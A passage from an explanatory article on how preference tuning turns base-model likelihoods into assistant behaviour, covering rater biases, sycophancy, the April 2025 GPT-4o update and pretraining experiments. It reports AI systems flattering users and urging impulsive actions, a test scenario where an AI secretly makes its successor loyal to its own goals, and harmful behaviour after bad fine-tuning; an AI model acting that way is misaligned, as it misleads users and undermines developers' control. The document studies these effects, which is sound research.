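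The formula treats every prompt separately and lets each answer's probability move independently. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts and answers, so training on one comparison can change others. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" over "Never" on single prompts that asked whether it agreed with a statement. Training made "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended. But averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" itself fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 during training, and much of that probability moved to "Yes", which reversed the model's opinion.

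They trace this to answers that the model represents in similar ways. Making "Never" less likely also makes "No" less likely, and the rest of the update can make a word with the opposite meaning more likely. The same thing happened with longer answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer some refusals over others, its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Leaving out the pairs with the most similar answers prevented the drop. A forecaster who knew the base odds and which answers the raters preferred would have expected the model to refuse more.

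### From single words to whole answers

Most values appear in whole answers, where the formula is harder to use. Suppose two pieces of career advice are each 100 tokens long, with average log probabilities of −1.0 and −1.2 per token. Their total log probabilities differ by 20, which makes the first answer nearly 500 million times as likely as the second. At β = 2, the second would need a reward advantage of 10 to become equally likely. When Xiao and colleagues drew two random answers to a prompt, the reference model often put nearly all of their combined probability on one of them, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length partly explain the imbalance.

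Such odds compare two exact wordings, whereas the relevant quantity is the share of all answers that express the value. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) gives the formula for the simplest case, in which every answer either passes or fails. It concerns image models, but the mathematics is the same. If a share q of the reference model's answers pass, and c is β times the extra reward for passing, the ideal tuned share is

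p = e^c × q / (1 − q + e^c × q)

If 10% of a reference model's career advice puts personal fulfilment first (q = 0.1) and c is 2, tuning raises the share to 45%. A tester could estimate q by sampling answers from the reference model and judging whether each one puts fulfilment first.

Usually, though, answers that express the same value receive different rewards. Shapira and colleagues show that the change then depends on the average of e^(βr) within each group of answers, not on the average reward. Suppose 80% of the advice puts financial security first and receives a reward of 1. The other 20% puts fulfilment first. Nine-tenths of that fulfilment advice is vague and receives 0, and one-tenth is excellent and receives 4. Its average reward is therefore 0.4. At β = 0.1, the share of advice that favours fulfilment falls slightly, to 19%. At β = 1 it rises to 37%, and at β = 2 it rises to 91%,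 with excellent answers making up nearly all of the fulfilment advice. Stronger tuning reverses the direction of the change even though the base odds and average rewards stay the same.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the reward usually comes only at the end of an answer. Whether tuning makes a model more likely to begin with "Love" therefore depends on the rewards for all the answers that could begin that way, from "Love, without question" to "Love is overrated".

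## How raters change the prediction

The formula for preference tuning takes the rewards as given, but they come from raters, whose choices may be related to the base model's likelihoods. If raters tend to pick the answer that was already more likely under the base model, tuning makes that answer even more likely. If they pick whatever agrees with the user, a prediction based on the same likelihoods can be right for one user and wrong for another.

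### A preference for familiar text

Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they judge easily processed text to be truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, infer that raters will favour text resembling what people usually write, and call this typicality bias. They use a base model's log probability as the measure of how typical an answer is, and split the reward into two parts:

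r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × ln P_base(y | x)

Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, and α is the weight raters give to familiarity.

Better answers might also be more likely, so an estimate of α has to hold quality fixed. Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, raters often found the answer with the higher average log probability per token more helpful. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 using likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, with standard errors of about 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

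In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer had the higher likelihood in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. This is weaker evidence, because most of these datasets had no separate correctness ratings, and in one of them GPT-4 made the judgments. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is probably both more likely under the base model and more helpful. Part of α may therefore reflect real quality. This matters for explaining why raters prefer likely text, but not much for forecasting, which only requires their choices to correlate with base likelihoods.

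Putting this reward into the tuning formula, with the base model as the reference, gives

P_tuned ∝ P_base × e^(β r_true + αβ ln P_base) = P_base^(1 + αβ) × e^(β r_true)

Typicality bias thus raises the base probability to a power greater than 1. Suppose again that a model gives answer A 20% and answer B 5%, with β = 2 and a true reward advantage of 1 for B. Without the bias, tuning puts B ahead by 1.85 to 1. With α = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so A's lead of 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1. B's reward advantage divides this by e² (7.39), which leaves A ahead by 2.17 to 1. Raters still prefer B, but they do so 58% of the time instead of 73%, which is too low to overcome A's original lead of 4 to 1.

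Zhang and colleagues fitted α to averages per token, but the power rule uses the log probability of the whole answer. Their estimate therefore makes the rule a plausible guess for one-word answers but far too strong for paragraphs. In the earlier example, the total log probabilities of two 100-token pieces of advice differ by 20. Applying an α of 0.57 to the totals predicts that raters choose the likelier one 99.999% of the time, while applying it to the averages per token predicts a more believable 53%. With β = 2, using averages gives an exponent of about 1.01 for answers of this length, compared with 2.14 for a single token.

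The derivation also assumes that tuning starts from the base model. If SFT has already changed the odds, raters will presumably still like familiar text, since what they find familiar doesn't depend on the model's training. Typicality bias therefore lets ordinary text frequencies influence the assistant through raters' preferences, even where SFT has removed the base model's leaning.

Tuning need not widen the gap between two base models. In the hypothetical tuning run, the models' odds of choosing "Love" over "Freedom" grew from 3 and 1.5 to 9 and 2.25 because we assumed that raters reward whatever each model finds likely. But if the same people judged the same pairs for both models, they would give "Love" the same bonus in each. If that bonus doubled the odds, they would become 6 and 3, and the first model's odds would still be twice the second's.

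### Narrower and wider answers

Zhang and colleagues use the power rule to explain mode collapse, in which a tuned model gives nearly the same answer every time. Five requests for a joke about coffee all produced the same joke. When they asked a model to name a US state, it said California 95% of the time and Texas in most of the other cases. When many answers are equally good, raters' preference for familiar answers breaks the tie, and the tuned model gives nearly all the probability to the base model's most likely answer.

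A tuned model may still retain the wider distribution it learned in pretraining. When asked for a range of states with probabilities attached, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures close to the frequencies of state names in a pretraining dataset. In creative writing, prompts of this kind recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Base likelihoods may therefore be a better predictor of the options an assistant lists than of the answer it gives when asked for only one.

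Less likely answers can also disappear even if the raters are unbiased, because an answer with a large enough lead in the reference model can stay ahead after tuning even when most raters prefer the other one. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across answers, so that ideally each answer's probability matches its share of the raters' preferences. In Llama 2 7B, this reduced their measure of the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57, where 0 is a perfect match. In theory, base likelihoods would then hardly matter, although the practical version still uses the reference model to recognise text that reads like normal language.

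Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, September 2026) measures how often two answers to the same prompt match. If 70% of people say yes to a question and 30% say no, two random people agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. The researchers gave four already tuned models further SFT on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the four models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough examples, all four came close to the human rate.

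On programming problems, the similarity of the models' solutions started at 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, and SFT moved it towards that level from above and below. This fits how SFT works, since it pulls a model towards its examples wherever the model starts. The experiment did not include preference tuning, but Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier work in which some model families lost the most diversity during SFT and others during DPO.

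A measure of repetition also can't show which answer is favoured. A model that says no 70% of the time scores 0.58, the same as the people who say yes 70% of the time.

### A preference for agreement

Typicality bias mostly makes base likelihoods better predictors, because it favours responses that are already likely. A preference for agreement can favour likely or unlikely responses, depending on what the user believes. Shapira and colleagues analyse sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. Researchers disagree about how sycophantic base models are, but the analysis applies to any starting level.

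Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects them. In the ideal case,

average g after tuning − average g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Both Cov and Z, the average of e^(βr), are calculated over the reference model's own answers. Tuning therefore increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights e^(βr). For weak tuning, the change is roughly β × Cov(g, r), so agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than other answers. The theorem holds for any trait; for example, g could record whether career advice puts personal fulfilment first.

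For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the share of the reference model's answers that have the trait. This factor is largest at q = 0.5 and close to zero when the model nearly always or nearly never shows the trait. The table assumes β = 1 and a reward that is 1 point higher for every answer with the trait.

| Share before tuning | Share after tuning | Change in points |
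|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 |

The log-odds rise by 1 in every row, but users would notice the change mainly in the middle rows. Raters will therefore probably have the most influence on questions where the base model is undecided. Shapira and colleagues say that a model's confidence in its own knowledge effectively eliminates the amplification, but this is true only when tuning is fairly weak. At β = 5, the same reward gap would raise a model's agreement from 2% to 75%.

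The analysis also gives a condition on the raters. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can create a reward gap between the two kinds of answer. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as

B = average over mixed pairs of ln [P(raters prefer the agreeing answer) / P(raters prefer the correcting answer)]

When the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly, agreeing answers get the higher average reward if and only if B is positive. If the fit is imperfect, this still holds as long as B is large compared with the error.

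B can be negative even when raters choose agreement more often than not. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is very bad. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet B is −0.09. Very weak tuning would reduce agreement slightly, but stronger tuning can reverse this effect, as with the career advice. At β = 1, a model that agreed with users half the time before tuning would agree 57% of the time afterward.

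B can be positive for users with opposite opinions on the same topic, so it isn't a leaning towards one side of a debate. When it is positive for both, tuning moves the assistant in opposite directions for the two users. A base model's average probability of endorsing a claim would then be a poor predictor of what the assistant tells either user. A tester would have to measure likelihoods with the user's opinion included in the prompt.

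*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Raters may find such answers more supportive, or they may share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but don't test this.

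### Testing the effect of agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They took factual questions and added a user who, for example, suggested a wrong answer or asked "Are you sure?" after a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of prompts.

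They then had an SFT model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The reward gaps came from a different model's answers, so they were a real forecast of this result, though picking the best of several answers doesn't change the model itself.

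A version of the model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the SFT version across all the prompts, which is more direct evidence about tuning. This result is slightly surprising because the rewards favoured correction on most of the prompts. It could be explained by larger shifts on the minority that favoured agreement, or by differences between real training and the ideal case.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop tuning from increasing agreement, a penalty on agreeing answers of

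λ = (1/β) × ln (average e^(βr) of agreeing answers / average e^(βr) of correcting answers)

or zero if this is negative. For the model that went from 50% to 73%, the penalty would be 1, and agreement would stay at 50%. The reference model's rate would then forecast the assistant's rate exactly, because the developer had arranged it. They haven't tried this in training, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement.

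Correcting one bias may also leave others in place. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that after such fixes, tuning favours other superficial features instead. It cites cases where attempts to stop reward models from favouring long answers lowered the models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where length mattered.

### Raters that are models

Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback based on written rules or from other models could avoid raters' biases. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or sycophancy, and compared which versions people and models preferred. People preferred the more sycophantic version about half the time. The three language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet)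 preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time.

The heavy flattery in these answers may have put people off, so the result doesn't rule out a human preference for subtler agreement. But it suggests that replacing human raters with models can make the bias worse. All three judges are old models, and newer ones may behave differently.

Reward models trained on preference data can exaggerate patterns in it too. In a sample of the training data for four reward models, raters picked the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had it. In the rewritten pairs, the models picked the structured version 89.5% of the time. People also liked structure in those pairs, so the pairs themselves account for some of the difference. But for jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. An accurate survey of what raters want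 can therefore still give the wrong reward for the tuning formula.

### Whose opinions tuning brings in

Raters also have political and moral opinions. An influential early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), compared models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of groups of Americans and found that tuning changed whose opinions a model matched. The table gives some of the scores for OpenAI's base model davinci and its tuned relative text-davinci-003. A score of 1 would mean identical distributions of answers.

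| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 0.810 | 0.690 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.779 | 0.673 |
| Attends religious services more than once a week | 0.796 | 0.668 |
| Never attends | 0.798 | 0.686 |

The tuned model matched all of these groups less well, but that can happen even if a model still favours the same opinions. Xiao and colleagues note that tuned models in this comparison often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99%. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy. A base model that expresses support 55% of the time matches the group well, and a tuned model that does so 99% of the time matches it badly, although both favour the same side. Liu and colleagues found that models tuned on survey answers similarly exaggerated majority opinion.

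Relative scores are less affected by this problem. The base model already matched young Americans better than older ones, and by a wider margin than the tuned model did, so this pattern did not originate with OpenAI's young raters. The base model matched people who never attend religious services almost as closely as those who attend most often, and a clear gap appeared only after tuning. Base scores would therefore have predicted the tuned model's ordering by age but not by religious attendance. The differences are small, and the comparison can't separate the raters' influence from that of the rest of the tuning data.

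*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that the choice of reward model mattered most for how closely its opinions matched people's. For all respondents together, the match ranged from 0.930 for the best reward model to 0.732 for the worst. Reward models were more consistent in which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. A forecaster who knew only that a developer used human feedback would therefore have some idea of which groups the reward model matched best, but much less idea of how well it matched any of them.

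### Ratings without a settled preference

Some ratings may not record an opinion. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same survey question months apart often gave unrelated answers, as if they had no opinion and were just being cooperative. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF data contain many such answers, which researchers call non-attitudes. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of conversations with models, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

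Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a rater's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, meaning judgments people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one rater gave 87 and later 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. These counts cover only the inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes.

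If raters with no real opinion answered purely at random, their ratings would make base likelihoods more useful for predicting the tuned model. Suppose 75% of raters with a real view prefer B, the reference model is four times as likely to produce A as B, and β = 2. The tuned model is then 2.25 times as likely to produce B as A. But if half of all ratings are coin tosses, B wins only 62.5% of comparisons, and the tuned model is still 1.44 times as likely to produce A as B. Collecting more of the same ratings would not change this, because it would only make the estimate of 62.5% more accurate.

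The noise may bias ratings in one direction, however. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than more consistent ones. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The scale could explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing highly inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

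*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that sustained stress or distressing work could also change which answers raters reward. Raters who work under the same conditions might change their preferences in the same way. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but reports no measured effect. Most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from people who label harmful content rather than compare answers.

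Their argument about averaging is sound whether or not the effect exists. Random effects of mood around a stable preference average out as ratings accumulate, but a lasting shift in one direction does not. Suppose rested raters are indifferent between a consoling answer and a practical one, while strained raters prefer the consoling one 70% of the time. If 40% of ratings come from strained people, the consoling answer wins 58% of comparisons, however many ratings the developer collects. At a tilt strength of 10, this modest preference would multiply the consoling answer's odds by 25. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem, because people under the same strain would tend to agree.

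### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A change in the source of the ratings has affected how a deployed assistant behaves. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

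OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals at once, and that their relative weights shape the model's behavior. The GPT‑4o update it discusses added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

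An example with invented numbers shows how a modest reweighting of the combined rewards could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, while thumbs data score the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the correction scores 0.4 higher overall. With 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher. If the two are equally likely under the reference model and β = 5, the first weighting makes the correction 7.4 times as likely as the flattering answer, and the second makes the flattering answer 2.7 times as likely as the correction.

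OpenAI describes its updates to GPT-4o as new post-training, which suggests that the sycophantic version and its replacement shared a base model. If they did, that model's likelihoods couldn't have predicted the difference in their behavior. But the episode doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

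The company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had trained the model to earn.

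## Whether differences between base models survive the same tuning

The two versions of GPT-4o apparently shared a base model and differed in their tuning. The reverse experiment applies the same tuning to different base models. If the tuned models still differ in the way their base models did, the base models' likelihoods can help a developer choose between them, even if those likelihoods don't predict which answer either tuned model will favour.

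### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

Christian and colleagues studied reward models built on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. A reward model can score any reply, so researchers can rank every token in its vocabulary as an answer to one question. In 2025, several of the same researchers had done this with the question of what the greatest thing ever is. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one from Gemma and one from Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for just over a quarter of the variation in how much their token rankings differed.

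The 2026 paper tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, on 54 versions of the question. Half of the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes in wording, such as "in the world" instead of "ever". The researchers compared two groups of words that psychologists had compiled. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "family" and "friendship", concern relationships.

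When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. If the models had merely favoured certain words, they would have ranked those words high in both cases.

The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included, on average, five communion tokens and no agency tokens, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion tokens and 2.33 agency tokens. Llama therefore leaned towards agency only in comparison with Gemma, and a Llama-based assistant probably would not name an agency word most of the time.

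The results for moral vocabulary were less consistent. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher as answers to a question about the best thing, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But Llama-based models also ranked authority words higher as answers to a question about the worst thing, and Gemma-based models did the same with loyalty and sanctity words. These differences may reflect how readily each model accepts those words as answers, more than what it treats as good.

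These ten models also differ in size and training, so the comparison alone can't show that the base model caused the difference. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, and several developers trained the models with different methods.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Christian and colleagues next examined the language models on which the reward models were built. They took 82 agency and communion nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies and ranked them by the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave them as answers. Both the pretrained models and Google's and Meta's own instruction-tuned versions showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal when the models were asked for the worst thing. The base models' probabilities would therefore have predicted which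 family's reward models leaned further towards each group of words.

To see whether other words distinguished the two models more, the researchers needed a score for every token. The tuning formula lets them treat the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities as an implicit reward. Used directly, this ratio gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever write. They therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

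score = ½ × (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. The table applies the formula to invented probabilities.

| Token | Gemma (p) | Llama (q) | ln q − ln p | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2.71 | 0.43 |
| "Love" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A stray symbol | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | −6.91 | −0.000003 |

The stray symbol has by far the largest log ratio, but its weighted score is almost zero because users would never see the difference. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". The weighted score then ranked these ten words above all others.

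In a comparison of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B over 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first at 0.504 and "Love" ranked second from last at −0.386, just above a formatting mark for bold text. The words from the original question were therefore among the largest differences between the two models, although the difference for bold text, which Gemma used more, was larger still.

"Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned models from the two families, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size. Some of that growth could come from the weighting. Doubling both probabilities doubles the score without changing their ratio, and larger models may concentrate more probability on a few answers. Google and Meta had also tuned their models differently, so these pairings can't show whether a difference survives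 identical tuning.

### Training on identical comparisons

In a controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same preference data and settings for both and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved copies, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578.

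The two reward models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based one raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy". This would be expected if the raters' comparisons pull both models towards a common standard without making them match.

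The top-scoring words fit the overall pattern less well. By the end of training, the Llama-based model's five highest-scoring tokens included "LOVE" and "SUCCESS", while the Gemma-based model's included "Wonder" and "Possibility" but no form of "Love". A forecaster using the base models would have predicted the average ranking of many words well, but not the single highest-scoring word.

The final gap changed as the amount of data varied from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and their source mattered little. A gap that stops shrinking during one run can therefore still be smaller after a run with more data. Developers can easily train on 100,000 comparisons, since Tice and colleagues used 270,000 preference pairs for DPO.

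More data didn't close every gap. Christian and colleagues also trained reward models from Qwen2.5 3B, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma. On the 77,000 comparisons, Qwen's lean did not shrink and may have grown. The gap between Qwen and Llama remained with the largest dataset. Another group trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and a large gap remained between those too. But that group deliberately preserved the language model's ability to generate text while training it to give scores, which may also have preserved its leanings. Nobody has tested how much of the gap this method explains.

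All these experiments started from instruction-tuned models, so some of the initial difference could come from Google's and Meta's own tuning. The pretrained models show the same split, so pretraining is the likely origin, but we can't tell from this how much each stage contributed. Later training can still shift an instruction-tuned model's leanings. When Liu and colleagues repeated their survey-answer experiment on instruction-tuned models, agreement with Democrats still generally rose with the share of Democratic examples.

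Liu and colleagues also compared training all of a model's parameters with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. In the one base model they tested, full training exaggerated the imbalance in the data more than LoRA did. Christian and colleagues used LoRA, so full training on the same comparisons might have further narrowed the gap they found.

Their measure is also narrow. Most of the evidence concerns single words, although the 2025 study found similar patterns in high-scoring replies of several tokens. Ranking "freedom" highly does not show that a model would advise the student with a career question to put independence before family. The training experiments covered only three model families, too few to say how often base models differ this much.

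### From reward models to assistants

Christian and colleagues did not use their reward models to tune an assistant. In theory, the base model can affect an assistant through both the reference model and the reward model. Suppose the odds of "Love" over "Freedom" are 3 in reference model A and 1.5 in reference model B, a factor of two. If both developers use the same reward model, ideal preference tuning preserves this factor. But suppose each developer builds a reward model from the same base model as the assistant, and A's reward model favors "Love" over "Freedom" by 0.2 more than B's does. At β = 2, the factor grows to 2 × e^0.4, or about 3. The same preference data can therefore widen a difference between assistants if the reward models inherit it too.

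*One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a similar risk for writing style. Reward models can be sensitive to the styles of particular model families, so a reward model might give higher scores to answers from a model in its own family because of their phrasing, regardless of their quality.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a psychological model of polite speech to test language models after preference tuning. *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy and Qian, 2025) illustrates the conflict between being honest and sparing someone's feelings with the example of a friend who asks how an awful cake tastes. People who try to do both often describe a one-star cake as "not amazing".

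In the experiment, a language model read how many stars the speaker would give the cake, a poem or a presentation, and chose one of eight remarks. The psychological model assumes that

P(remark) ∝ e^(α × (ω₁ × informativeness + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × impression))

Informativeness is how well the listener can work out the speaker's true opinion. Kindness is how favourable an opinion the listener will infer, and impression is how well the remark conveys the balance of informativeness and kindness that the speaker wants to project. That balance is φ, which runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure informativeness. The three weights ω are how much each goal matters to the speaker, and α is how strictly the speaker follows those weights. The researchers found the values of ω, α and φ that best explained each language model's choices.

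Murthy and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets, using both DPO and PPO. With either dataset and either method, Qwen put more weight on informativeness than Llama and less on the impression it made. UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, raised the weight on informativeness in both models, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness, led to more weight on kindness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. Murthy and colleagues report that the datasets shifted the models without making them converge.

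The projected balance φ was an exception. After DPO, Qwen's φ was close to 1 and Llama's was lower, but after PPO, φ was about 0.7 in all four combinations. Every PPO run used the same reward model, which may have made φ more similar across the two models, although the ideal formula wouldn't predict this.

This study is more relevant to assistants because it measures how a language model weighs honesty against kindness in a concrete situation. But it also started from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama, so the persistent difference may come from Alibaba's and Meta's tuning as much as from pretraining. Murthy and colleagues note that they first gave the models the same supervised fine-tuning, which may have reduced the differences.

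### Changing only the pretraining data

Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in size, vocabulary and pretraining data, among other things, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one difference. Tice and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which described AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

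The researchers tested the models on scenarios with two options. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers told the base models that they were AIs before they chose. All four models then went through the same SFT, on about 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, including results with a system prompt that calls the assistant helpful, honest and harmless.

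| Pretraining text about AI | Base model | Tuned, no system prompt | Tuned, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 35 | 34 |
| Mostly filtered out | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51 | 27 | 21 |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9 | 13 | 9 |

The difference between the first and last rows survived tuning, but it shrank from 36 points to 22 without the system prompt and 25 with it. In log-odds, it fell from 2.08 to 1.26 and 1.59, respectively. Ideal preference tuning with one shared reward would have kept it at 2.08, and complete supervised fine-tuning on these questions would have removed it. The result lies between these two outcomes, which makes sense because the tuning data covered general assistance and misuse more than scenarios like these.

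In the third row, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI was the worst before tuning and the second best after it, so the order of base models is not a reliable guide to the order of their tuned versions. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The same kind of text had the opposite effect on tuned models when they added it only near the end of pretraining. Those base models made misaligned choices 67% to 74% of the time, and with the system prompt their tuned versions still did so 42% to 43% of the time.

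Across the eleven variants with published results, the rank correlation between misalignment before tuning and misalignment after tuning with the system prompt is 0.79, so the base models' answers were a good guide to the broad order. Among the six variants trained on extra documents about good behaviour, the correlation is −0.14. The best of these six base models chose the misaligned option 0.9% of the time and the worst 9.2%, but both ended at about 9% after tuning. A developer could have used the base results to reject the worst models, but not to choose between the good ones.

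The synthetic documents covered the same situations as many of the test questions, so the models might have learned particular answers instead of a general tendency. To check, the researchers also tested the models on 1,503 questions drawn from a textbook, for which they had written no documents. On these, extra documents about good behaviour reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% in the base models. After tuning with the system prompt, the rates were 31% without the extra documents and 7% with them. The benefit extended to new questions, but these also only asked the models to choose between two written options.

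The effect extended less well to other traits. In the base models, the same documents lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy on a personality test, but tuning removed most of the differences between models. Stories about kind AI characters in everyday settings also helped much less with the high-stakes scenarios than documents about those scenarios did.

Tice and colleagues then trained the tuned models on about 1.9 million conversations containing multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the models' misalignment rates stayed roughly the same. They didn't move back towards their rates from before tuning, although the spring theory of Ji and colleagues suggests they would. But after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, all four models gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. No pretraining mixture consistently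 reduced this effect. One model that had read the extra documents about good behaviour recommended absolute censorship after learning to give risky financial advice.

The pretraining documents therefore affected which model made better choices after ordinary tuning, but did not reliably protect against later harmful training. It is also unknown whether the benefit would survive a leading developer's tuning. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, did only one training run for each mixture, and chose safety data aimed mainly at preventing misuse. Data aimed at preventing deception and power-seeking might have improved the weaker models more and reduced the gap.

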